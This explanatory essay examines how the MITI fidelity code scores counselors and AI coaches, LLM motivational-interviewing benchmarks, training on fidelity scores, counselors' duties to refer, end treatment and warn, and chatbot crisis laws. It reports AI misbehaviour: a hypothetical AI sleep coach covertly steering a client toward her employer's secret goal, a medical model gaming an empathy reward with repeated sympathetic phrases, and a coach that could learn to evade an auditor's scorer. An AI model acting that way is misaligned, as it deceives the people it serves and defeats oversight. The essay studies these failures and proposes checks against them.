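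The coder gives partnership and empathy a 4 each. Cultivating change talk gets only a 2, because the client twice said she would like to sleep better and the coach didn't follow up either time. Softening sustain talk gets a 4, because the coach didn't dwell on her one complaint about early alarms.

Another coder rates the same recording, but her form gives the change goal as "return to full-time work". The coach followed up nearly every remark in favor of full-time hours, so the score for cultivating change talk rises to 5. When the client praised her free afternoon, the coach acknowledged it and ended the sentence by mentioning the team. Moyers and colleagues list this kind of two-sided reflection as an example of top-scoring work on softening sustain talk, so the score for that is also 5.

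The last column of the next table shows a fairer coach. This coach knows that the employer wants full-time hours, but asks about free afternoons as often as about the team. To keep the comparison simple, this coach has the same relational scores and counts.

| Measure | Original coach, sleep goal | Original coach, full-time goal | Even-handed coach, full-time goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 2 | 5 | 3 |
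| Softening sustain talk | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Technical score | 3.0 (fair) | 5.0 (good) | 2.5 (below fair) |
| Partnership | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Empathy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Relational score | 4.0 (good) | 4.0 (good) | 4.0 (good) |
| Complex reflections | 60% (good) | 60% (good) | 60% (good) |
| Reflections per question | 2.0 (good) | 2.0 (good) | 2.0 (good) |
| MI-adherent total | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MI-nonadherent total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

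Changing the goal on the form from the sleep goal to the full-time goal raised the original coach's technical score from barely fair to perfect. The behavior counts stayed the same because a coder tallies them without considering the change goal. Given the sleep goal, a strict coder might ask why so much of the session was about work and deduct a point for partnership, which would lower the relational score to 3.5, still fair. Given the full-time goal, she would have no reason to question the focus on work.

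The even-handed coach treats the client best but is the only one to miss a threshold. Moyers and colleagues warn that the MITI is of limited value when a clinician doesn't want to influence the client toward any particular goal, and that such a clinician may score low while acting properly. But they also suggest using the MITI to help select people for training and hiring. An employer who did that with the wrong goal on the form would hire the coach who steers the client instead of the even-handed one.

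### Manner and aim

The MITI restricts a counselor's manner quite a lot. If she lectures, shames or warns the client, or gives advice without leaving the choice to him, the coder records it.

Fidelity coding restricts a counselor's aim only when she announces it. Prescribing goals is one of the examples given for the lowest partnership score, but a counselor can pursue a goal for two months without prescribing it. Each step the sleep client's coach took earns credit. The definition of a complex reflection even includes choosing part of what a client said to take the conversation in a different direction.

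In one of the manual's examples, a counselor introduces a new goal honestly by asking whether she may spend some time on smoking and adding, "I know you didn't come here to talk about that." Coders count this as seeking collaboration. The client hears the new goal and can say no. The sleep client's coach never asked, but coders have no code for failing to make a request the counselor should have made. Persuasion is the only code that depends on permission, and the coach steered with questions and reflections instead.

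The coding form has a space for the target change but not for who chose it. It would be much more useful with two more lines, one for who set the goal and one for when the client agreed to it. A coder could fill in the second from a recording of the first session. For the Travelers return-to-work app, the first entry would be the insurer, and the second would differ for each worker.

An older version of the MITI at least made the issue easier to see. *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, a Swedish training trial, reports that coders using version 3.1 gave separate global scores for autonomy and direction. A counselor who pushed hard toward a goal while respecting the client's freedom could score high on both, but coders still used the goal given on the form.

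### Whether coders agree

Coding is only useful if two coders who hear the same session give similar scores. Theresa Moyers and colleagues tested this for the fourth version of the MITI in *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)* (2016). Four trained undergraduates coded 50 recordings of real treatment sessions. Their agreement was good to excellent on most measures, but not on emphasizing autonomy or the percentage of complex reflections. The weaker agreement on emphasizing autonomy is unfortunate because that code is the one most directly about the client's freedom to choose.

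Other teams' raters have disagreed on different parts of the code. *Psychometric properties of the German version of the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code* reports mostly good to excellent agreement across 28 recordings, except on complex reflections and nonadherent behavior. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* describes a trial of a community program that relies on MI. The researchers used an older version of the MITI and dropped all five global scores because their raters agreed too little. The global scores are the only part of the MITI that depends on the goal, so the remaining scores measured only manner.

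Coders need a lot of practice to reach good agreement. The manual for version 3.1.1, as cited in *Primary care nurses’ performance in motivational interviewing*, recommends more than 40 hours of initial training, and coders probably need weekly group practice after that. Coders at the laboratory in the Swedish trial received 120 hours.

In *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a trial with US veterans' and military health staff, the researchers mailed recordings for scoring to two outside consultants who didn't know which training each person had received. The Swedish coders knew which group each counselor was in, which could have biased their scores.

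### Coding in ordinary practice

Clinics probably rarely code sessions outside research, though nobody seems to have counted how often they do. Supervisors in the Washington State clinics seldom looked at recordings, and coding a recording takes more effort than listening to it.

Even researchers often skip fidelity coding. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* (2010) cites a review in which only one of 14 studies of motivational interviewing (MI) had used a validated instrument to check that counselors were practicing it. If a trial without such a check finds that MI failed, the counselors may not have been doing MI.

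### What coded feedback does for skill

The best evidence that coding improves counselors comes from William Miller and colleagues, in *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (2004). They randomly assigned 140 licensed addiction professionals to one of five conditions:

- a workshop only
- a workshop, then feedback on coded recordings of their own sessions
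- a workshop, then individual coaching
- a workshop, then both feedback and coaching
- a waiting list, with materials for studying alone

Coders scored recordings of the counselors' sessions before training, just after it, and 4, 8 and 12 months later. The workshop alone improved skill more than self-study did, and adding feedback, coaching or both improved it further. The gains mostly lasted for the year.

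Counselors' ratings of their own skill in motivational interviewing were unrelated to coders' assessments of their recorded sessions. This is a strong argument for coding, because a clinic will learn almost nothing by asking its counselors how well they practice the method.

Later research mostly supports this. In *Sustaining Motivational Interviewing* (2014), a meta-analysis of training studies, Craig Schwalbe and colleagues found that counselors' skills faded after a workshop unless they received feedback or coaching, and that three or four sessions over six months were enough to maintain those skills. But many counselors still don't become very good at motivational interviewing. In *Treatment Fidelity of a Nurse-Led Motivational Interviewing-Based Pre-Treatment in Pain Rehabilitation*, the nurses met few of the proficiency thresholds.

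These studies show that coded feedback makes people better at motivational interviewing, but not that it makes them steer clients less. In the 2004 trial, clients' change talk rose clearly only when their counselors had received both feedback and coaching. That increase is welcome in addiction treatment, but with the sleep client, a coach who had received better feedback would have been even more effective at getting her to argue for full-time work.

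### Ten language models under the MITI

An AI coach can be scored in the same way. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), by a team at a psychiatric hospital in Bengaluru, is the most thorough study so far. It tested ten models from a public leaderboard as of May 2025, three proprietary and seven that anyone can download.

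The researchers used two sets of conversations. The first was 96 short transcripts about alcohol or tobacco, based on training videos and remembered sessions. An addiction psychiatrist rewrote the counselor's lines as well as she could, with no time limit. The second was 34 recorded sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and real patients. For each counselor turn, a model generated its own reply from the original conversation up to that point. Two coders scored the results without being told which counselor had produced them.

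On the written transcripts, eight of the ten models scored at least fair on all four competence measures, and none of the ten showed nonadherent behavior. The psychiatrist showed the most adherent behavior, followed by Grok-3. The three best models were then tested on the real sessions.

| Measure on the 34 real sessions | Psychiatrist | Best three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 39% | 96% or more |
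| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8 or more |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

Jha and colleagues also ranked the counselors on each session, with a penalty for long replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

The models can clearly produce responses that meet the written criteria for good MI. The comparison with the psychiatrist is less convincing, as Jha and colleagues partly acknowledge. A counselor who says "yeah" at the right moment may help a patient keep talking, but "yeah" gets no code, while a complex reflection always counts. A model that answers every remark with 40 words of interpretation will score higher than she does, but could be exhausting to talk to. Other researchers have described such a high share of complex reflections as undesirable.

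The patients' replies were also fixed: whatever the model wrote, the patient's next line was what he had originally said to the psychiatrist. The model was then given the psychiatrist's words in place of its own, so it never had to respond to a patient it had annoyed or misunderstood. It also couldn't drift during a session, because each new reply followed the psychiatrist's earlier words.

Results from live conversations are much worse. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with human actors and got a technical score of 2.5 and a relational score of 2.7, both below fair. That study used a simpler prompt, so fixed replies may not explain the whole difference.

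The models got a lot of help from their prompt. Jha and colleagues tried increasingly detailed versions to improve adherence, and the final one explains change talk, sustain talk and each MI skill at length. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that a tailored prompt slightly reduced GPT-4's inappropriate advice, though the model remained marginally worse than therapists overall. A chatbot without such a prompt might lecture, as the ones in the Brown University ethics study did.

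Coder agreement was mostly good. The researchers measured it with intraclass correlations, which are 1 when two coders agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.90 for the global scores, but only 0.42 for seeking collaboration. One of the two coders had also written the human version of the 96 transcripts, so she may have recognized her own lines even without a name attached.

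The same prompt could be used to steer clients with almost no changes. It describes rising change talk and falling sustain talk as signs of success, and instructs the model to highlight change talk in its summaries but to "be sure to not sound insincere by ignoring sustain talk". In a session on drinking, this is standard MI. But the model takes the target behavior from a short description of the case, where a provider could write "return to full-time work". Nobody has tested how well the models would do with a goal the client hadn't agreed to, and the prompt doesn't instruct them to check whether the client has agreed.

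### Training a model not to argue

Providers shape their models through training as well as prompts. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, July 2026) examines the effects of training an AI counselor to stop arguing with clients. The title is a motivational interviewing (MI) term for how a counselor should respond when a client defends the status quo. She should accept what he says without arguing, but keep the subject of change open. She can fail by confronting him or by capitulating, which means dropping the subject to keep him comfortable.

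Chen and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 3 on two scales based on the MITI. Goal persistence measures whether a reply keeps the conversation on the change the client came to consider. Relational attunement measures whether it respects the client's freedom and responds to what the client said.

The study started with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 452 moments from published counseling transcripts in which a client had just resisted change. By default, the models confronted the client in 24% to 60% of their replies and capitulated in 3% to 9%.

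The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimization, a common method that uses pairs of replies to the same message. It makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, while a setting called β limits how far the model can move from its original behavior. The rejected replies were all confrontations in one version and all capitulations in another.

An AI judge compared the trained models with the originals on 142 new moments. A win rate of 0.50 means the two did equally well.

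| Model trained against confronting | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.55 |

All three models became less persistent, and two became more attuned. In one example, a client says he drinks only five or six beers over a whole evening. The original model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that, while the trained model tells him he has made a good point. In a single run with a looser β, Qwen3-8B's persistence fell further, to 0.26, and its attunement rose to 0.73.

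Training against capitulation changed very little, probably because the models rarely capitulated in the first place. Instructing Qwen3-8B to roll with resistance produced the highest attunement, 0.81, and the small loss of persistence (0.45) could have been due to chance. A provider that wants a less argumentative coach should probably try a better prompt before retraining the model.

The human check on these results was weak. Three coders with two years of counseling training scored 96 of the replies. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.42 for attunement and only 0.13 for persistence. Two of the coders agreed fairly well about persistence (0.65), but the third gave high marks to pushy replies. When the coders compared pairs of replies, which is closer to how the study measured its main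 results, their majority agreed with the AI judge 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement, ignoring ties. This agreement is enough to support the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

Coders with counseling training couldn't agree on what persistence looks like in a single reply, which suggests that steering may be hard to measure. They might agree more if they judged a whole session, as coders do when they use the MITI.

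Chen and colleagues treat lost persistence as a drawback, correctly reasoning that persistence toward the goal is legitimate in MI because the client chose it. They don't assume that their results apply to goals that a system imposes. For the sleep client, less persistence would be a benefit, since a coach trained that way might have let her enjoy her free afternoon.

### Scoring every conversation

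Software can already do some of the coder's work. The company Lyssn sells AI-generated MITI 4.2.1 scores as feedback for clinicians. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) describes a method that codes patients' speech from audio, without a manual transcript. A text-based AI coach is even easier to score because the transcript already exists.

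Automated coding removes the problem of sampling, because software can read all two months of the sleep client's sessions.

Software could also code what the client says. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a web page from the University of New Mexico center where the code originated, explains that the MITI leaves out clients' change talk to keep coding short. Software doesn't need to save time that way, so it could label each of the client's remarks about work as for or against full-time hours and calculate how often the coach followed up on each kind. If the coach followed up on 18 of 20 remarks in favor and 3 of 20 against, that would be better evidence of steering than anything on the MITI form.

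Moyers and colleagues caution that global scores are harder to give for sessions under ten minutes, and they suggest using only the behavior counts for sessions of two to five minutes. Many chatbot conversations are that short. The counts alone don't measure the direction of a conversation, so a scorer should combine a client's chats and score them as one record.

An automated scorer could also score the same record against several goals, as in the sleep client's example. One would be the goal she stated at the beginning. Chen and colleagues did something similar by having a model summarize each client's goal from the first six turns of the conversation. The others would be goals the provider or its customers might have, such as full-time work or a longer subscription. In the example, the coach's technical score was 3.0 for the client's goal and 5.0 for the employer's.

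A gap in one client's record doesn't prove much, because people who ask about sleep often do want to talk about work. But if the average gap is much larger among one employer's staff than among private customers, somebody should read that employer's instructions to the coach. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison, and the MITI wasn't designed for it, so it would need testing on coaches with known hidden goals.

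### Training on the score

A provider that can score every conversation will be tempted to train the coach on the scores. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) did this in *TherapyGym* with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a fidelity scale on which raters score 11 cognitive behavioral therapy skills from 0 to 6.

The researchers first built an AI judge and compared its scores with those of two licensed practitioners, finding an average correlation of 0.56. Human raters in one of the scale's early studies reached a reliability of 0.59. The judge was therefore not much worse than a person, though people don't agree very well on this scale.

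They then had small models counsel simulated patients and rewarded them for high scores. The reward was the sum of the scores on nine of the skills, each divided by 6, minus 0.1 for each of four safety failures, such as ignoring a crisis. One extra point on a skill added 1/6, or about 0.17, so a one-point gain in agenda setting could more than offset the penalty for failing to address a suicidal patient.

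The training still worked well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main model's average score rose from 0.16 to 0.59 with the judge and from 0.15 to 0.57 with the human experts. The similar gains suggest that the model did not merely learn to fool the judge. Stuffing replies with therapy keywords did not raise the score. The rate of safety failures found by the experts fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

*Doctor-R1* (2025) trained a model for medical consultations and rewarded it partly for empathy. Early in training, the model began repeating sympathetic phrases that gave the patient very little information. Daily reviews of about 50 of the highest-scoring conversations revealed the problem. The reward also covered eight qualities and heavily penalized serious errors, so the model couldn't score well through sympathy alone. The MITI limits the same problem in human counselors' scores to a small extent, because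 coders normally stop counting a repeated affirmation after the first two or three.

Reading high-scoring conversations will catch a model that cheats, but it won't help if the form lists the wrong goal. If a model were trained on the MITI with "return to full-time work" as the change goal, the most effective way to raise its score, without cheating, would be to do what the sleep client's coach did. Human experts who scored its conversations using the same form would also give them high marks.

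Anyone checking for steering therefore needs a measure that the provider doesn't train on. An outside auditor could keep its scorer and its list of suspected goals secret, and have human coders rescore a sample of sessions without seeing the provider's form. If the provider obtained the scorer and trained against it, the coach might learn to steer in ways the scorer misses, and the auditor would have to replace it. The auditor also needs the client's statement of her goal from the first session, saved before anyone knows how the coaching will turn out.

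## Duties to refer, to end treatment and to warn

A counselor can score well in every session and still be the wrong person for the client, or continue treatment for months after it has stopped helping. Counselors therefore have duties about when to refer a client and when to end treatment. They also have duties about when to break confidentiality because somebody is in danger.

### Four duties

| Duty | Where counselors find it | Who would probably notice a breach |
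|---|---|---|
| Refer a client whose needs exceed the counselor's competence | ACA code, A.11.a and C.2.a | A supervisor or the client's next counselor |
| End counseling that isn't helping | ACA code, A.11.c | Hardly anyone, unless somebody measures progress |
| Don't abandon a client | ACA code, A.12 | The client, immediately |
| Protect people in danger | ACA code, B.2.a, and state law | Police, relatives or a court, usually after the harm |

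Under the American Counseling Association's 2014 code, a counselor who lacks the competence to help a client must suggest suitable alternatives, and must end the counseling even if the client declines them. For example, a career counselor who isn't competent to treat bulimia can't keep seeing a client who turns out to have it just because the client wants to stay.

A counselor must end treatment once it is "reasonably apparent" that the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed. Psychologists have nearly the same rule, Standard 10.10. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment*, that rule also covers a therapist who no longer has the skills the client needs. Neither side has much reason to suggest ending treatment, because the counselor would lose a fee and the client may enjoy the conversations.

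Counselors can end counseling without abandoning the client. In the glossary of its 2026 draft code, the American Counseling Association defined abandonment as an inappropriate or arbitrary ending "that puts the client at risk". Counselors avoid this by discussing the ending beforehand, recommending other services and staying in touch with whoever takes over. They must also arrange cover for holidays and illness.

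### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The duty to protect other people comes mostly from one California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

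Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued after a therapy patient killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when therapists know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, they must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

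California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Most states now have some version of the duty. Others only permit a therapist to warn, and the Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to create a duty. The counselors' code is compatible with both kinds of law because section B.2.a lifts confidentiality when disclosure is required to prevent "serious and foreseeable harm" to the client or to identified others, which covers suicide as well as violence.

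It isn't clear that duty-to-warn laws save lives. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across states as their laws changed, and found about 5% more homicides where warning was mandatory. This may be because patients say less if they expect a call to the police, or because therapists avoid dangerous patients. A 5% effect on all homicides seems too large, since most killers are not in therapy, but the study is a reason not to assume that more warnings are always better.

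The duty to warn is the only one of the four duties that can require a counselor to reveal what a client told her in confidence. It does little to limit steering, because it applies only when somebody is in danger.

### Referring a client away because of values

Counselors have disagreed most strongly over whether they may refer a client elsewhere because they disapprove of what the client wants. Two lawsuits from 2009 and 2010, both involving Christian students training as counselors at public universities, shaped the argument.

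Julea Ward, at Eastern Michigan University, read in a new client's file that he wanted help with a same-sex relationship. She asked her supervisor whether to refer him immediately or only if the session required her to affirm the relationship. The supervisor reassigned the client. The university then expelled Ward for imposing her values and discriminating.

The trial court ruled for the university in *Ward v. Wilbanks*, but in *Ward v. Polite* (2012) the Sixth Circuit decided that a jury should hear the case. The code of ethics then in force did not ban referrals over values, and it expressly let counselors choose whether to work with terminally ill clients who wanted to explore end-of-life options. The university claimed that trainees could never refer clients, but it couldn't produce a written policy, and it had once excused a grieving student from counseling a grieving client. The judges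 thought a jury might conclude that the university had really expelled Ward out of hostility to her religion. They didn't rule that she was right, and no jury ever decided the case. The university paid her $75,000 to settle, according to *After Sixth Circuit Loss, Eastern Michigan U Settles with Expelled Counseling Student*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE.

Jennifer Keeton, a student at Augusta State University in Georgia, told a classmate that if a client came out as gay, she would tell him his behavior was wrong and try to change it. If that failed, she would send him to a conversion therapist. The faculty required her to attend workshops, read ten articles, spend time with gay people and write monthly reflections. She refused, and the university expelled her. In *Keeton v. Anderson-Wiley* (2011), the Eleventh Circuit declined to order her readmission. It found that the faculty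 had acted because she intended to impose her views on clients, and that she was free to hold those views.

The two rulings don't really conflict. The Sixth Circuit pointed out that Keeton insisted on trying to change her clients, while Ward only asked to refer a client to another counselor.

The association's 2014 code then closed the gap that had helped Ward. Section A.11.b bars counselors from referring clients "based solely on the counselor's personally held values, attitudes, beliefs, and behaviors". Because of the word "solely", a counselor who disapproves of gay couples can still say that she lacks the skills to counsel them, and the rule on competence then directs her to refer them. The code calls for her to get training but sets no deadline.

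Tennessee, by contrast, passed a law in 2016 that protects counselors in private practice who refuse to help with goals or behavior that conflict with their "sincerely held principles". To be protected, they must coordinate a referral to someone who will help, and the client must not be in imminent danger of harming himself or others. The counseling association opposed the law and moved its 2017 conference out of Nashville.

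Supporters of such refusals argue that nobody benefits from a reluctant counselor. The Sixth Circuit judges thought that Ward's client had "perhaps received better counseling than Ward could have provided". Ward's lawyers stress, in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Ward v. Polite*, that she saw a conflict coming and asked her supervisor what to do. The ACLU of Michigan, by contrast, backed the university's right to remove a student who wouldn't follow the code. Opponents also argue that a client who is turned away may feel judged at an especially bad time, and that a small town may have no other counselor. A profession can also reasonably demand the skill of setting one's own opinions aside.

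The timing of a referral seems to matter more than either side admits. Ward asked to refer her client before they met, so he never learned of the request. A client who comes out in his third month of counseling and then hears that he needs a different counselor will know that his coming out is the reason.

### Whether keeping the client limits steering

The 2014 rule stops a counselor from referring a client elsewhere because she dislikes his goal. She has to work with him for months without imposing her values, even if she still dislikes the goal. If she thinks his relationship is a mistake, she may, without noticing, ask a few more questions about its bad weeks.

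A referral removes that risk only if the next counselor accepts the client's goal. Keeton planned to refer the client to someone who would push harder in the same direction, so the referral itself would have been steering. Tennessee's condition is better here because it requires the new counselor to be willing to provide the help the client asked for.

Nobody seems to have studied whether clients do better when a disapproving counselor keeps them or refers them. Without that evidence, it is probably most sensible to let a counselor step aside if she does so early and discreetly and a willing replacement is ready, and otherwise to require her to keep the client and have a supervisor listen to the session recordings. Similarly, a provider that won't support a certain goal should have its AI coach openly decline and name another service, rather than accept the client and quietly work against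 the goal.

None of this would have helped the sleep client. Her coach had no objection to her goal, but it also had a second goal, which was her employer's secret aim of getting her back to full-time hours.

### Whether therapists notice that a client is getting worse

Therapists have a duty to end treatment once its failure is apparent, but they are surprisingly bad at recognizing failure. Corinne Hannan, Michael Lambert and colleagues (2005) asked therapists at a university counseling center to predict which of 550 clients would end up worse than they started. Although the therapists knew that about 8% of clients usually do, they named only three, one of them correctly. Forty clients got worse. A formula based on clients' questionnaire scores flagged 36 of those 40, but also wrongly flagged a number of others.

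Derek Hatfield and colleagues (2010) examined therapists' notes on clients whose questionnaire scores had clearly deteriorated. The therapists had recorded any worsening in only about a fifth of cases. They may have noticed some changes without writing them down, so this figure probably understates how often they noticed.

Therapists also rate their own skill generously. Steven Walfish and colleagues (2012) surveyed 129 mental health professionals, who on average placed themselves at about the 80th percentile, and none rated themselves below average.

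### Whether monitoring improves results

Routine outcome monitoring means giving clients a short questionnaire at every session or so and showing the therapist the scores. In Lambert's system, clients answer 45 questions and get a total score from 0 to 180, where higher is worse. Software compares each client's scores with the usual progress of people who started at a similar score, and alerts the therapist if the client is doing much worse than expected.

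Kenichi Shimokawa, Lambert and David Smart (2010) combined six early trials with 6,151 clients. Among clients who had gone off track, about 20% ended treatment worse than they began if their therapists got no alerts, compared with about 9% if therapists got alerts and about 6% if they also got tools for working out what had gone wrong. But most of those trials took place at one university's counseling center, and Lambert helped develop the questionnaire.

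Broader reviews find much smaller benefits from feedback. A Cochrane review by Tony Kendrick and colleagues (2016) pooled 12 trials with 3,696 participants and found a difference in symptoms of 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Kim de Jong and colleagues (2021) reviewed 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations overall and 0.17 for patients who were off track. In an English trial with 2,233 patients, Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues (2018) found that off-track patients whose therapists got feedback finished about one point better on a 27-point depression scale.

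Monitoring is therefore clearly better than therapists at spotting trouble, but it improves outcomes only slightly. This makes sense, because an alert doesn't include advice on what to do differently. Monitoring is still cheap enough to be worthwhile, yet in a survey of American clinicians by Amanda Jensen-Doss and colleagues (2018), only about 14% used monitoring questionnaires at least monthly and more than 60% never did.

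The 2014 code requires counselors to "continually monitor their effectiveness" (C.2.d) but does not specify how. The American Counseling Association left that standard out of the professional responsibility section of its 2026 draft, where the only new monitoring duty concerns the counselor's own well-being. The association has since withdrawn the draft for revision, so the standard may return. Dropping it would be a mistake, because the duty to stop failing treatment has little effect if nobody checks whether treatment is working.

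### Crisis rules for companion chatbots

Legislators have so far concentrated on the duty to refer users in crisis. New York acted first, with a law on AI companions that took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users, at least every three hours of continued use, that they aren't talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

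California enacted SB 243 on October 13, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). Under the bill's text, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a hotline or crisis text line. Operators must also publish their protocols, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

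From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts (LegiScan's *CA SB243*). The state will post data from the reports on its website, according to *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

The number of referrals is a poor measure. An operator whose chatbot shows a hotline to everyone who writes "this job is killing me" would report a very high number, and the reports won't include whether anyone called. Operators also write their own protocols. Both laws cover companions, meaning systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so a provider could argue that a sleep coach isn't covered.

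### What the companies do in an emergency

The main chatbots now show crisis contacts when a user shows signs of being suicidal. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to point users to hotlines, and since September 2025 parents who link their account to their teenager's can get an alert if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to monitor conversations with Claude and show a banner with local helplines. Character.AI, which makes companion characters, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025.

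OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI also has something like a Tarasoff procedure. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers look at conversations in which users plan to hurt others, and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not reporting self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy. The procedure failed to stop a shooter who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over violent content months earlier but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police. It later said it had lowered the threshold.

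A therapist in the same position would have had a state or provincial standard to apply and a board or court to answer to. OpenAI wrote its own threshold and alone judged whether the messages met it. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so with a lower threshold, even a very small rate of false alarms would send police to many people who were writing fiction or venting, and others would learn to keep quiet.

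### How reliably chatbots refer

Purpose-built mental health apps have done badly in tests. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested 29 chatbots, including apps sold for mental health, by posing as a user whose risk of suicide was rising. None met all the criteria for an adequate response, which included giving the right emergency number without prompting. About half met a looser standard, and the rest responded inadequately.

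The large companies report much better results for single messages than for long conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic published how often several of its models responded appropriately on suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97% | 99% |
| Simulated conversation over many turns | 56% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% | 70% |

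The last row is the hardest test because the model has to change course after mistakes it did not make. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult suicide and self-harm cases, up from 77% for the previous version, and stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable because they used different tests, and each company graded its own product. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

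Earlier that year, OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The psychiatry editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* also warns that a long conversation or simple rewording can defeat them. In coaching, the safeguards may therefore be least reliable for the people who depend on a chatbot most, since they probably have the longest histories with it.

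### The ordinary duties

Almost all of this concerns emergencies. For general chatbots, at least, referral covers little besides crises.

Chatbots suggest seeing a therapist, often too readily, but then typically go on answering. A counselor who lacks the competence to help a client has to stop treatment even if the client refuses the referral. Working beyond competence was among the risks in the Brown University study. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, reached a similar result with Stanford psychiatrists in November 2025. Posing as teenagers, its testers found that leading chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide fairly well but missed signs of eating disorders and psychosis that emerged gradually over a conversation.

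No major chatbot company appears to have a rule for stopping when coaching fails. The break reminders in ChatGPT and in the state laws depend on how long someone has been chatting, so users see the same message whether they are getting better or worse.

Chatbots can also abandon people in ways a counselor couldn't. A chatbot that answers a suicidal message with a phone number and refuses to say anything more has referred the user but also left her alone. Providers also withdraw whole products, whereas a counselor who closes her practice has to help her clients find somebody else. Woebot closed its app in June 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT almost overnight, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many people complained.

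Software can make an ordinary referral when someone has agreed to take the case. Limbic Access, a chatbot used by England's National Health Service, asks people about their symptoms and refers them to a local talking therapy service, where staff receive the answers and arrange an assessment. Johanna Habicht and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for Limbic, studied about 129,400 patients at 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% at services that used the chatbot and by 6% at similar services that didn't. The services weren't randomized, so the chatbot may not explain the whole difference.

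### A workable rule

An AI coach could follow the ordinary duties if its provider fixed four things before the first session.

1. **A measure of progress.** The client picks the goal, and the coach tracks it with a standard questionnaire. The sleep client could fill in the Insomnia Severity Index, which has seven questions and runs from 0 to 28, once a week. Researchers often treat a drop of six points as a real improvement.

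2. **A stopping threshold.** Suppose she starts at 18. If she hasn't reached 12 by week six, the coach tells her that it isn't working and offers a referral. If she rises to 24, it does so immediately. And if her sleep is good for three weeks in a row, the coaching ends because she no longer needs it.

3. **A receiving service.** A named clinic agrees in advance to take these clients within a set time. With the client's permission, it gets a short summary, and the coach keeps offering basic support until the first appointment. The provider takes no commission, which the counselors' code also forbids.

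4. **An outside check.** A regulator or auditor sees how many clients crossed the threshold, how many the clinic accepted and how long they waited. California already makes a crisis protocol a condition of operating a companion chatbot, and it could do the same with these figures.

The thresholds would need testing, because sleep varies from week to week and some clients get worse before they get better. People also stop answering questionnaires. Those who are doing badly may be the most likely to drop out, so the provider should treat several missed questionnaires as a reason to check on the client.

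Capacity is a bigger problem. About 27 million American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, based on Pew's figure of 10%. If 5% of them got worse and accepted a referral, that would be more than 1.3 million people, or over 220 for every professional at Talkspace. An AI coaching provider that can't find enough clinics to take its referrals would have to limit how many clients it takes on, as a human practice does when it is full.

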